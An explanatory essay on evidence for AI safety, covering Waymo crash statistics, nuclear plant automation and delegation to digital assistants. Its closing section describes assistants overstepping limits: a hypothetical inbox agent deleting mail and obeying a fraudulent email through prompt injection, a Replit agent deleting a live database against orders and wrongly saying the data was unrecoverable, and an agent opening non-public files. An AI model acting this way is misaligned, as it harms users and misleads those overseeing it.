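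In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four cities from 2021 to 2024. Its paper, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), counted only crashes that a person would ordinarily report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers' 4.06. They had 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The paper is a preprint submitted to a journal.

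### Making the crash records comparable

During those years, federal rules required driverless car companies to report almost any contact. One company reported a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park. Human drivers report far less. The federal government estimated that over half of American crashes in 2019 were not reported to the police, including about a third of those with injuries.

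Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 reports from all companies and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They dropped about a quarter of these because the incident happened off public roads, a person was driving, or there was no real crash. For each of the remaining 736, they judged from the description whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed any disagreements. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents, 64 of which involved driverless Waymos. For human drivers, they used police records and official mileage estimates for the same urban areas. They left out freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time.

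The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about which incidents to exclude. The 736 incidents included 372 with driverless Waymos, and counting all of them would give Waymo about 7.4 crashes per million miles, above the human rate. Waymo's advantage would disappear if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 Waymo incidents they left out, or 45%. Their own check suggests a smaller error, because federal records mentioned police involvement in 16% of the incidents they had excluded across all companies. If they were wrong about 16% of the excluded Waymo incidents, Waymo's rate would be about 2.3, still 44% below the human one. They also counted every "maybe" against Waymo, and these made up 39 of its 64 crashes.

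| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

The Austin result is based on too few crashes to mean much. Waymo had two crashes there, and would have had 1.9 at the human rate. With one fewer crash, its rate would have been 48% below the human rate instead of 4% above it.

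The San Francisco result is more interesting because 25 crashes are enough to take seriously and Waymo's advantage there is only half as large as elsewhere. The human crash rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo mostly drove in the city itself. Denser areas generally have more crashes per mile, so the comparison probably understated Waymo's advantage.

Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, although chance could explain that difference. The study shows no advantage for cyclists, but that result rests on three crashes.

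### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a longer record, covering 271.3 million driverless miles in five urban areas up to June 2026. It claims 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure means about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

An obvious objection is that Waymo is evaluating its own safety record. Waymo replies that its crash counts come from reports it must file with the government, that anyone can download the data, and that its researchers have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals. The mileage figures, however, come only from Waymo, and IIHS had to rely on them too. But Waymo would have had to overstate its miles more than threefold to cancel the IIHS result.

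The choice of human benchmark matters more. Waymo compares itself with human drivers who have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure for human drivers is 1.49. In San Francisco the gap is wider, at 6.71 against 1.27. Waymo raises the human rate to allow for unreported injury crashes, but by only about half. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from Waymo giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This is reasonable, because a car that drives mostly downtown should not be compared with human drivers in quiet suburbs, but it makes the benchmark depend heavily on the company's model.

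A harsher test compares Waymo's injury rate of 0.67, which includes minor injuries that nobody would report to the police, with the IIHS benchmark. Waymo's rate is still 55% lower. Waymo said in September 2026 that at least 841 people had avoided injury because of its cars. With the IIHS benchmark, the number of injury crashes avoided falls from 841 to about 220. Waymo does better against both benchmarks, but how much better is uncertain.

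Both comparisons use the average for all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, notes that the figures may not show how Waymo would compare with an attentive, sober driver. Waymo says it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare Waymo with either the average driver or an attentive one. On their figures, attentive drivers would need to crash about a third as often as the average driver to match Waymo. The average is the right benchmark for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but it is too low for a careful driver deciding whether to ride in one.

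Jacobs also points out that nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Crashes on slow streets are milder, so this could make Waymo's injury figures look better than they should. Nobody can work out by how much, because there is no mileage data broken down by speed limit.

Empty cars also make these figures look better, because a Waymo on its way to a pickup has no occupant to injure. Of the 64 crashes, 31 involved empty cars. Waymo answers that crashes in which an airbag inflates have also fallen by 82%, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. Empty trips add traffic, but a robotaxi would have to drive more than five miles for each human mile it replaced before injury crashes increased on Waymo's benchmark, or more than two miles on the IIHS benchmark.

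### What a clean record can prove

Injury crashes are common enough to count. Deaths are much rarer, and for rare events a short record without any failures is weak evidence.

Suppose a machine makes *n* decisions, each with the same small chance *p* of a failure, and one failure does not make another more likely. The chance of getting through all of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which a clean record would happen only one time in 20:

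(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If software processes 300 invoices without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%, though it may well be far lower. This result excludes only higher rates, because they would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time.

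Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this to driverless cars in 2016. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars do at least as well, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million) without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

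Waymo's 271.3 million miles come very close to the distance required if there are no deaths. But in January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo did nothing wrong, but the death still counts because the human statistics also include blameless drivers. One death raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7 and the required distance to about 435 million miles.

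In the IIHS study, Waymo had no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but that distance is too short for the record to prove much. Human drivers in the same cities had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, so at their rate Waymo would have had about 1.1. A machine exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have had a one in three chance of no fatal crashes over the same distance.

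Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to test separately whether its cars reduce deaths, so it offers indirect evidence. When it simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo's drop in serious injuries is stronger evidence because it comes from real roads. That evidence would be misleading only if the software avoided ordinary bad crashes but occasionally made a catastrophic mistake that people don't make.

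The rule also assumes that the machine stays the same, but Waymo keeps updating its software and counts the miles of all versions together. If the newest version had driven 10 million miles without a death, the upper limit for that version alone would be 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 27 times the national rate. The belief that it is safer than this rests on earlier versions and on Waymo's testing before each release.

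### The same rule for a reactor

A common target for nuclear plants is less than one case of core damage, in which the fuel overheats and may melt, per 10,000 reactor-years. A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. An AI system that ran reactors would need about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage to show from experience alone that it met this target.

The world's reactors have accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation since the 1950s, with core damage at Three Mile Island, at Chernobyl and in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. If all of the roughly 440 reactors now in the world adopted the AI tomorrow, demonstrating its safety would take about 70 years and would expose everyone to the risk that the demonstration was meant to rule out.

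Engineers estimate the risk of a meltdown at a conventional nuclear plant by measuring how often pumps, valves and sensors fail, which happens often enough to count, and calculating how likely those failures are to coincide. Nuclear regulators have noted that nobody can yet supply such a failure rate for an AI component.

Simulation is one way round this. An algorithm that decides when to shut a reactor down could face 30,000 simulated emergencies in a short time, and if it got them all right, the upper limit on its error rate would be one in 10,000. That limit applies only to emergencies like the simulated ones. Wiener had the same worry about war games.

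People can collect evidence about self-driving cars by letting them drive, because each crash harms only a few people and the fleet can be stopped if the results are bad. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which introducing cars that drove slightly better than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones. Following the same policy with a nuclear reactor could lead to the loss of a city.

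### When every car runs the same program

Even for cars, that reasoning fails if many of them go wrong at once. Human drivers make different mistakes at different times, but Waymo's cars run closely related software, so they are open to the common-cause failures that nuclear regulators fear in reactors. The average safety record can look excellent until a situation arises that confuses every car that meets it. By Waymo's own count, its cars have avoided 841 injury crashes. If a fifth of its 4,488 cars had an injury crash on the same day, that would wipe out the gain. On the IIHS benchmark, a twentieth of the fleet would be enough.

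Nothing like that has happened. The closest event was on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that replies came late.

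The cars shared a weakness that could not be found by studying one car alone, which was that many of them could need help at once. If each of 1,000 cars asks for help once every 200 minutes and each answer takes a minute, five employees can keep up. If a blackout makes every car ask once every four minutes, the company needs 250. Crash statistics mostly miss this kind of failure, because a stopped car can delay a fire engine without crashing.

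Waymo's recalls show how one fault repeats across a fleet. On 19 April 2026, five of its cars drove into freeway construction zones in the Phoenix area, according to The Washington Times (2026), and on 18 May seven drove between the cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the cause as software that failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Twelve human drivers would have been unlikely to make the same odd mistake on just two days.

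Waymo restricted its freeway driving and recalled the software, but its cars entered closed lanes again. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, lists eight more entries between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo then tightened its limits, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways across the country. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Nobody was hurt in the closed lanes.

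The other recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. In May, a Waymo stopped correctly at an officer's signal, but the software did not retain the instruction once passing vehicles hid the officer, and the car set off and hit another vehicle.

A single software update can fix a fault across a whole fleet, but the update may not work. In December 2025 Waymo recalled software that let cars set off again while a school bus was still flashing its red lights. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the update meant to fix this had failed, and most of the violations under review happened after Waymo installed the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

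Human drivers also pass stopped school buses and stray into roadworks, and nobody has compared their rates with Waymo's. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, but its published safety figures cover only surface streets. Its good record therefore does not include freeways, where its cars repeatedly entered closed lanes.

### Data that would settle the matter

The evidence on injuries is already good in the cities where Waymo has driven most. It mainly lacks a benchmark for attentive drivers, which researchers could build by recording many volunteers as they drive and counting only the miles they drove sober and watching the road.

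There is much less evidence about other companies' cars. Cruise, which withdrew its driverless cars in 2023 after one dragged a pedestrian, had 50 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS data and Zoox had 10, but neither published enough about its mileage to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues want the government to require every company to report its miles by month, place and type of operation, and to keep one clear record per crash. They also want it to stop companies from blacking out whole crash descriptions. Tesla would then have to use the Cybercabs' own data to show how safe they are.

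Researchers need more miles to compare death rates. Suppose Waymo's true rate of fatal crashes is half the human rate that IIHS found. Over 900 million miles, human drivers would have about 20 fatal crashes and Waymo about 10, which would give researchers roughly a four in five chance of telling the two apart. Waymo had driven over 220 million miles by March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and added about 50 million by June. At that pace it would need about three more years to reach 900 million, or less if the fleet keeps growing.

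No number of ordinary miles would settle whether driverless cars share a dangerous fault, because those miles don't include the conditions that would expose it. Companies could test for shared faults by cutting the network connection, simulating a citywide blackout and sending each update to a few cars first. Regulators could ask how many cars made the same mistake on the same day, how long cars blocked roads, and how many requests for help went unanswered. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces broader data reporting and emergency zones that driverless cars must leave when told to. If the records showed that a fleet's worst days were no worse than a city's worst days with human drivers, the low average would be much more reassuring.

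## What AI decides in nuclear power plants

In American nuclear plants, current AI tools mostly search documents, sort reports and help draft paperwork, while people run the reactor with automatic equipment that follows written rules. Yet Yampolskiy and others count reactors among the things that AI already controls. Companies and governments want AI to do more. How worrying that is depends partly on what plants had automated before AI arrived.

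### The automatic shutdown

A reactor makes heat when uranium atoms split and release neutrons, which split more atoms. Control rods absorb neutrons and can stop this chain reaction. In most American reactors, electromagnets hold the shutdown rods above the core, so the rods drop if the magnets lose power.

A reactor protection system measures conditions such as power, pressure and temperature, typically with four separate sets of instruments. When two of the four show that a measurement has passed its limit, the system shuts down the reactor without needing anyone's approval. It cuts the power to the magnets holding up the control rods, which fall into the core within a few seconds.

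Shutdown requires votes from two of the four sets, so one broken sensor can't stop the plant needlessly. Having four sets also makes a missed shutdown unlikely. Suppose each set has a 1% chance of failing to respond when needed, and the failures are independent. The system fails only if at least three sets fail together, which has a probability of about 4 × 0.01³, or four in a million.

Four sets help much less if they do not fail independently. If all four ran copies of one learned program that misjudged 1% of dangerous situations, the chance of missing a needed shutdown would still be 1%.

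A reactor is still dangerous after a shutdown because the radioactive material in its fuel keeps producing heat. Just after shutdown, this heat is about 6% or 7% of full power, or around 200 megawatts in a large reactor. Other automatic systems therefore start pumps that inject water if, for example, the pressure in the reactor drops too low.

### What only a licensed operator may do

The federal rules written for today's large plants allow only NRC-licensed operators and supervised trainees to use the controls that directly change the reactor's power. A licensed operator must be at these controls whenever the reactor is running, and a more highly qualified senior operator must be in the control room. Anyone working on other equipment that could affect the reactor's power needs the knowledge and consent of the operator at the controls, so a grid manager who wants less electricity from the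 plant has to ask for it.

In an emergency, a senior operator may also approve an action that breaks the plant's licence conditions, if people need protection immediately and no permitted action would clearly provide it. The rules rely on human judgement here because nobody can write instructions for every accident.

US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules allow some automatic control. Conventional equipment in many plants can already move control rods to keep the temperature steady while an operator watches. A plant that wanted to use a machine-learning controller for this would have to satisfy the NRC that the new design was safe. A plant with nobody at the controls would need an exemption or different rules.

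### When the override was the mistake

The most serious accident at an American nuclear power plant began at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania at about 4 am on 28 March 1979. Pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut itself down eight seconds later, as designed. A relief valve that had opened to lower the pressure stuck open, and coolant began to escape. A light on the control panel had gone out, which suggested to the operators that the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the valve had been sent the signal to open.

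About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and injected water. Less than three minutes later, the operators shut off one pump and cut back the flow from another. They had learned in training to fear overfilling the system, and one gauge showed the water level rising. But that gauge measured the level in a tank near the leak, where steam forming in the reactor was pushing water upwards while the core lost water. Nobody stopped the leak for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

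The presidential commission on the accident, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, concluded that it would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The commission also criticised their training, the control room's design and the NRC. More than 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes. The same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, and operators there had also cut back the cooling too soon. That reactor was at low power and was not damaged, but a clear warning never reached Three Mile Island.

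Operators have also shut down reactors when automatic systems failed. At the Salem plant in New Jersey on 25 February 1983, the protection system signalled a shutdown, but both circuit breakers stuck and did not cut power to the magnets holding up the control rods. About 25 seconds later, an operator pressed the manual shutdown button, which opened the breakers by a different mechanism, and the rods dropped.

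At Salem, an operator shut down the reactor after the automatic system failed to do so. At Three Mile Island, operators reduced emergency cooling that had started automatically. A plant can therefore let either people or machines start a protective action, but set strict conditions for stopping one. American plants now do much of this by telling operators what they must check before they reduce emergency cooling. Under the same principle, a learned system could shut the reactor down early but never prevent a shutdown, though unnecessary shutdowns also carry some risk.

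### What AI does in the plants now

Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) cites an October 2026 IEEE Spectrum report that companies had offered AI to nearly all of the 94 American reactors that year and that most had accepted. One product is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which the Californian company Atomic Canyon opened to the whole US fleet in August.

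World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes NIVA's first two tools. One answers questions from regulatory guides and technical reports. The other finds records of similar problems at other plants, searching by meaning as well as keywords. Atomic Canyon trained the search models on more than 53 million pages of NRC data, and plants tried NIVA for six months before the launch. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded after Three Mile Island partly to share lessons between plants, helped develop it. An operator who asked this kind of tool about stuck relief valves in 1979 might have found the Davis-Besse case.

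Plants also produce many condition reports, which record anything from a broken office chair to a leaking pipe. Experienced staff spend tens of hours sorting them, according to Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has built a tool called MIRACLE to help analyse them.

Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) reports that Bill Gates's company TerraPower uses AI to check plans and designs for the new Natrium reactor in Wyoming, and that Gates also recommends it for paperwork such as permits. Jackson Harter, a scientist at Idaho National Laboratory, said that AI gets a regulatory or safety document "between 70 and 90% of the way there" and that the expert remains responsible for it.

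IEEE Spectrum stressed that NIVA and the language models from another supplier, Nuclearn, report to people and stay well away from plant operations. They do not control anything, but some newer products come closer to the work of running a plant. In July, Nuclearn (2026) announced a tool that combines sensor readings with maintenance records to help staff diagnose equipment alarms as they happen. The company says several plants already use it and respond to alarms faster, but has given no figures. In August, Nuclearn (2026) announced plans to build "AI-assisted operator decision support" with GSE Solutions, which makes simulators for training operators.

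An alarm tool might have helped at Three Mile Island by picking out the few alarms that mattered. It could also have done harm by wrongly confirming that the valve had closed. After the accident, the NRC required plants to install a much simpler aid, which calculates from pressure and temperature how close the coolant is to boiling. Operators can check this calculation against a table, which they cannot do with a language model's explanation. Argonne National Laboratory, another US government research centre, is trying to combine the two approaches. Its system uses a separate diagnostic tool to identify the fault and generative AI to help explain it to operators, according to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*.

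### Plans for reactors with few operators

In December 2025 Rian Bahran, a senior official for nuclear reactors at the US Department of Energy, described a more ambitious future at a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports that he showed a slide forecasting less than 5% "human intervention during normal operations". In his talk, he described a more modest role for software, which would detect small problems early and recommend action.

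The 5% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of. If it refers to adjustments to the plant, conventional equipment already makes most of them. If it refers to hours of work, it means cutting nearly all the staff. The figure also covers only normal operations, and people matter most when something abnormal happens. Bainbridge's objection applies, since operators who rarely intervene would get little practice for when they must.

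Idaho National Laboratory and the chipmaker NVIDIA are working on PROMETHEUS, which POWER (2026) describes as a first demonstration of an autonomous reactor driven by AI. The project is not yet complete.

Companies developing microreactors, which are small reactors meant for sites such as a mine or a military base, have a strong financial reason to reduce staff. Under the rules for large plants, a site with one running reactor needs four licensed operators on each shift, or about 20 people to cover the whole year. If each costs $200,000 a year, the total is $4 million. For plants running all year, that adds about 46 cents per megawatt-hour at a 1,000-megawatt plant and about $91 at a 5-megawatt plant, which could easily make the smaller project unaffordable. Developers therefore want a few people in a distant control room to supervise several reactors.

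Remote operation doesn't require AI, because a conventional system could keep a microreactor steady and shut it down if the connection failed. A microreactor's small size also makes it easier to cool. One that produces 10 megawatts of heat at full power produces only about 0.6 megawatts just after shutdown, which a suitable design can lose to its surroundings without pumps. The case for removing on-site operators therefore depends more on the reactor than on the software. But a remote crew can't go and look at a valve, and an attacker who broke into the network might reach many reactors at once.

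### China's plan

In July 2026 the Institute of Modern Physics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences published a plan called "AI for ADANES". ADANES is a proposed nuclear energy system that would produce power, make new fuel and transform spent fuel, though some accounts, including *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026), treat it as the AI itself. Zhang (2026), in *China unveils AI road map to advance intelligent nuclear energy systems*, notes that CiADS, the facility meant to test the engineering, is still under construction.

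The reactor in ADANES would be subcritical, meaning its chain reaction cannot sustain itself. A particle accelerator fires a beam at a target, which releases the extra neutrons needed to keep the reaction going. If the beam stops, the chain reaction dies away.

This removes one danger but creates a difficult control problem. If each generation of neutrons is 0.97 times as large as the last, every neutron from the target leads to a total of 1 / (1 − 0.97), or about 33 neutrons. If the ratio rises to 0.98, the total is 50, so the power rises by half even though the beam has not changed. The accelerator, target and reactor all affect one another. The fuel would also go on producing decay heat after the beam was switched off, and decay heat melted the core at Three Mile Island.

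Yicai's *加速器驱动先进核能系统智能解决方案发布* (2026) lists four main uses for AI in the plan: faster simulation, control to keep the beam steady, early warning of faults, and help with safety assessment. Beam control would give AI a direct role in running the plant, while the other uses could remain advisory. Sun and Zheng's *我国首创人工智能赋能核能技术路线全球首发* (2026) reports the institute's claim that combining data, physical models and expert experience resolves the conflict between opaque AI and an industry that tolerates no safety failures. This claim is about a design, and the institute's schedule starts with tests of the principle and the engineering, followed by a demonstration and then wide use.

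### Experiments with learned control

Researchers have mostly tested learned control of reactors in simulators. In *Nuclear Microreactor Transient and Load-Following Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Leo Tunkle and colleagues (2025) used trial and reward to train a program to turn the drums that regulate a simulated microreactor, so that its power followed a changing target. In short runs, the program followed the target more closely than a conventional controller. Over 300 minutes, the conventional controller was more accurate, but the learned one stayed within 1% of the target despite having trained only on short runs. The learned controller coped better when the researchers added random errors to the power readings.

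The result is promising for routine control, but the simulation heavily simplified the reactor, and following a power target is different from handling a burst pipe. The study also shows that conventional control is a strong alternative. A plant that already holds its power steady gains little from a slightly better controller that is much harder to check.

In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues reported in Nature that an AI program trained in a simulator had controlled the magnets of an experimental fusion device in Switzerland and held its hot gas in several shapes. If such control fails, the gas cools almost at once and there is no core to melt, so the researchers could try the program on the real machine much sooner than anyone could in a power reactor.

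### Paperwork as safety work

Critics argue that AI can cause harm even if it only handles documents. Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety specialist, and Heidy Khlaaf, the head AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, made this case in the institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025). They note that AI companies want 5 to 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2028, while nuclear projects often take 10 to 20 years and a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt. This gives the companies a reason to press for faster licensing. Guerra and Khlaaf object to treating licensing as mere paperwork, because engineers find hazards by working through the safety analysis. If AI writes the analysis, it may read well even though the engineers have learned nothing from it.

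Guerra told 404 Media that she feared serious accidents caused by small AI mistakes that cascade, or by "humans losing the know-how and safety culture to act as required." Khlaaf said that combining AI-written safety analysis with so little human intervention would move away from human control in a way unheard of in other safety-critical sectors. The two proposals make each other riskier, because a plant with few operators would depend more heavily on its safety analysis being right.

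In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that leaking acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. For years, staff had been recording rust in air filters and cleaning acid deposits off equipment without connecting them to a hole in the lid. Software that sorted each report separately might have marked them all as minor, while software that compared thousands of reports might have found the connection sooner than people did. The example supports using AI to look for patterns, but not letting it decide alone which reports people can ignore.

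Developers reply that the industry is short of people. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, told Axios in *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* that he saw no way for nuclear power to expand as planned without generative AI. He wants it to help workers, never replace them. According to ITHome's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, he also expects people to remain involved in running plants for a very long time, because he believes a machine should not make decisions that could affect operations. Harter replies that time saved on drafting leaves more time to develop and test safety measures.

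That is persuasive if managers spend the saved time on safety. They could also use it to cut staff or shorten the schedule, and an industry under pressure to build quickly has reason to do both. By Harter's estimate, an expert must still correct 10% to 30% of a document, and has to find the mistakes first. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, add that harmful decisions may not show for decades. Engineers set the height of Fukushima Daiichi's seawall before construction began. A plant could therefore use AI-drafted documents for years without trouble and still not know whether they contained a serious error.

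### Gaps in the rules

The NRC asked the Southwest Research Institute, a research organisation in Texas, to check whether its rules were adequate for AI. The institute found possible gaps in 71 of the NRC's regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the regulations, and sorted the gaps into eight kinds, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The most common kind was in guides that assume a person does routine testing and monitoring.

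Most of the regulations themselves require that a task be done without saying who must do it. This gives plants freedom to use AI, but it may also let human checks disappear without any rule changing. One exception is that models of emergency core cooling must be based on physics. The review also found it unclear whether operators should still train for tasks that AI had taken over, and whether AI systems should have a switch that hands control back to people.

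The institute suggested writing new guides on AI in general instead of amending each old one. The NRC has since published another AI plan, in September 2025, and held a public workshop on regulatory questions and its own use of AI on 15 September 2026. After an executive order two weeks later, the agency began replacing the term "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence. The NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that both terms refer to the same technologies, so its mention of "SI-enabled plant monitoring systems" does not imply that the systems outperform people.

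The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses AI to strengthen its reviews of licence applications, which could help its staff find inconsistencies in thousands of pages. But if an applicant drafts its safety analysis with a language model and the regulator checks it with a similar one, both models may overlook the same hazard.

### What a safety case for AI control would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Making one for an AI controller is easier if the plant keeps its conventional protection system. The company then has to show how often the controller's mistakes would need the protection system to act, and that the protection system would work whatever the controller had done.

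Suppose the protection system fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and the company wants the controller to add no more than one such failure per 100,000 reactor-years. The controller may then cause at most one extra shutdown every ten years. By the rule used earlier for clean driving records, demonstrating this would take about 30 reactor-years without an extra shutdown, which 15 reactors could collect in two years. If the AI replaced the protection system, showing the same level of safety from experience alone would take about 300,000 reactor-years.

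The calculation fails if the controller can put the plant in a state that the protection system wasn't designed for. For example, the controller might keep every measurement within its limit while concentrating too much heat in one part of the core. The company would have to show that the limits still protect the reactor in every state the controller could reach, and that a fault in the controller could not disable the instruments that trigger the shutdown.

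The Southwest Research Institute also wants AI systems to recognise input that differs greatly from their training data, detect strange outputs and stop errors from spreading. Three Mile Island shows why recognising unfamiliar input is difficult. The operators misread a high water level and low pressure, each ordinary on its own, because they had not learned what the two meant together. A system trained mostly on normal operation could make the same mistake.

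AI advice to operators needs a different kind of evidence, because the automatic shutdown cannot protect a plant from bad decisions about cooling after the reactor has shut down. Licensed crews could work through simulated accidents with and without the AI, including some in which its advice was wrong. The company would need to show that crews did better overall with the AI and did not follow dangerous advice. It would have to repeat the trials after major software updates and after crews had used the system for a few years.

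Verma and Williams found only limited attempts to write safety cases for AI in such industries, and the two they cite deal with hypothetical systems. They doubt that traditional methods can provide the certainty nuclear power requires. Until someone produces a convincing safety case for AI in a real reactor, the regulators have good reason to let AI search records but not control the reactor.

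## Do small delegations to digital assistants stay small?

Users can usually let a digital assistant do more than read email by pressing "allow", whereas a nuclear plant has to satisfy a regulator before its AI can do more than search records. If small delegations do grow into a loss of control, it is likely to happen with digital assistants, because each step is easy and nobody else reviews it. An assistant could do more than its user asked, and even one that never does could leave people unable to do the work themselves.

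### "Clear my inbox"

Suppose a woman who runs a small building firm has 4,000 messages in her inbox and tells her digital assistant, "Clear my inbox." She wants to see the dozen that matter, but the assistant has only those three words, a description of its tools and whatever it has stored about her.

The model first turns the request into a plan. It might list the messages, sort them into groups, delete the junk and answer anything that needs only a short reply. The user chose none of these steps. "Clear" could have meant moving everything to an archive, which she could reverse in a minute, but the model took it to mean deleting and replying.

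It then starts to act, and each action needs a rule that she didn't supply. To find junk, the assistant searches for messages with an "unsubscribe" link and deletes all 2,600 of them. Most are advertising, but a few are tax reminders that her accountant sends through a mailing service. When a customer asks whether work can start on Monday, the assistant says yes because her calendar is free, although the customer hasn't paid for the last job. A fraudster posing as a supplier writes that its bank details have changed, and the assistant updates the record.

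If asked, she would have said not to promise dates to people who owe her money. She could not have listed every such limit in advance, because she had never needed to think about most of them.

The fraudulent email also exploits a weakness specific to assistants. The model receives the user's request and the contents of her mail as text, so a stranger can write something in an email that the model treats as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Developers train models to resist it and add checks around them, but these defences don't stop every attack.

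Greene had these missing limits in mind when he asked how to delegate anything without delegating everything. He told Conn that the background assumptions in a request are "unspecified and fairly loose, but nevertheless very important." An employee shares most of these assumptions, asks when unsure, and could lose their job.

Greene was speaking in 2017, when machines had little grasp of such assumptions. Today's models have learned from a huge amount of writing about how people behave. If the builder asked a current assistant what could go wrong when it cleared her inbox, it would probably mention tax letters and fraud. The difficulty now is that an assistant may have this knowledge and still not apply it halfway through a task, when nobody has asked about the risks.

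Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management theory, where it means the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without considering whether they are right. In current AI systems, safety training and the developer's instructions set the limits of this zone, and the model complies with anything inside it. Deleting 2,600 emails breaks no safety rule. Tomašev and colleagues want assistants to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to check with the user. That would have saved the tax reminders. But an assistant that asks about everything is of little use, and a new employee takes months to learn which questions are worth asking.

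An assistant can also choose the goal, not just the means. Conn's article starts with a map app that picks the route, then describes a hypothetical car that infers that its passenger wants to eat and picks the restaurant too. An assistant that infers that the builder wants less email might decline the invitations that produce it. It would be serving what she seems to want, but making a larger choice than she had delegated.

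### Assistants that went further than asked

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding assistant from Replit. He had told it to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It also wrongly told him that he could not recover the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would keep test databases separate from live ones.

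Greene's question does not quite cover this case, because Lemkin had stated the limit, though only as text for the model to read. The surrounding program still allowed the assistant to delete things.

In June 2026 an agent from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The people at risk had not delegated anything. Users can protect their own files by choosing an assistant's permissions carefully, but they can't set the permissions on someone else's website, which depend on how well its owner has secured it.

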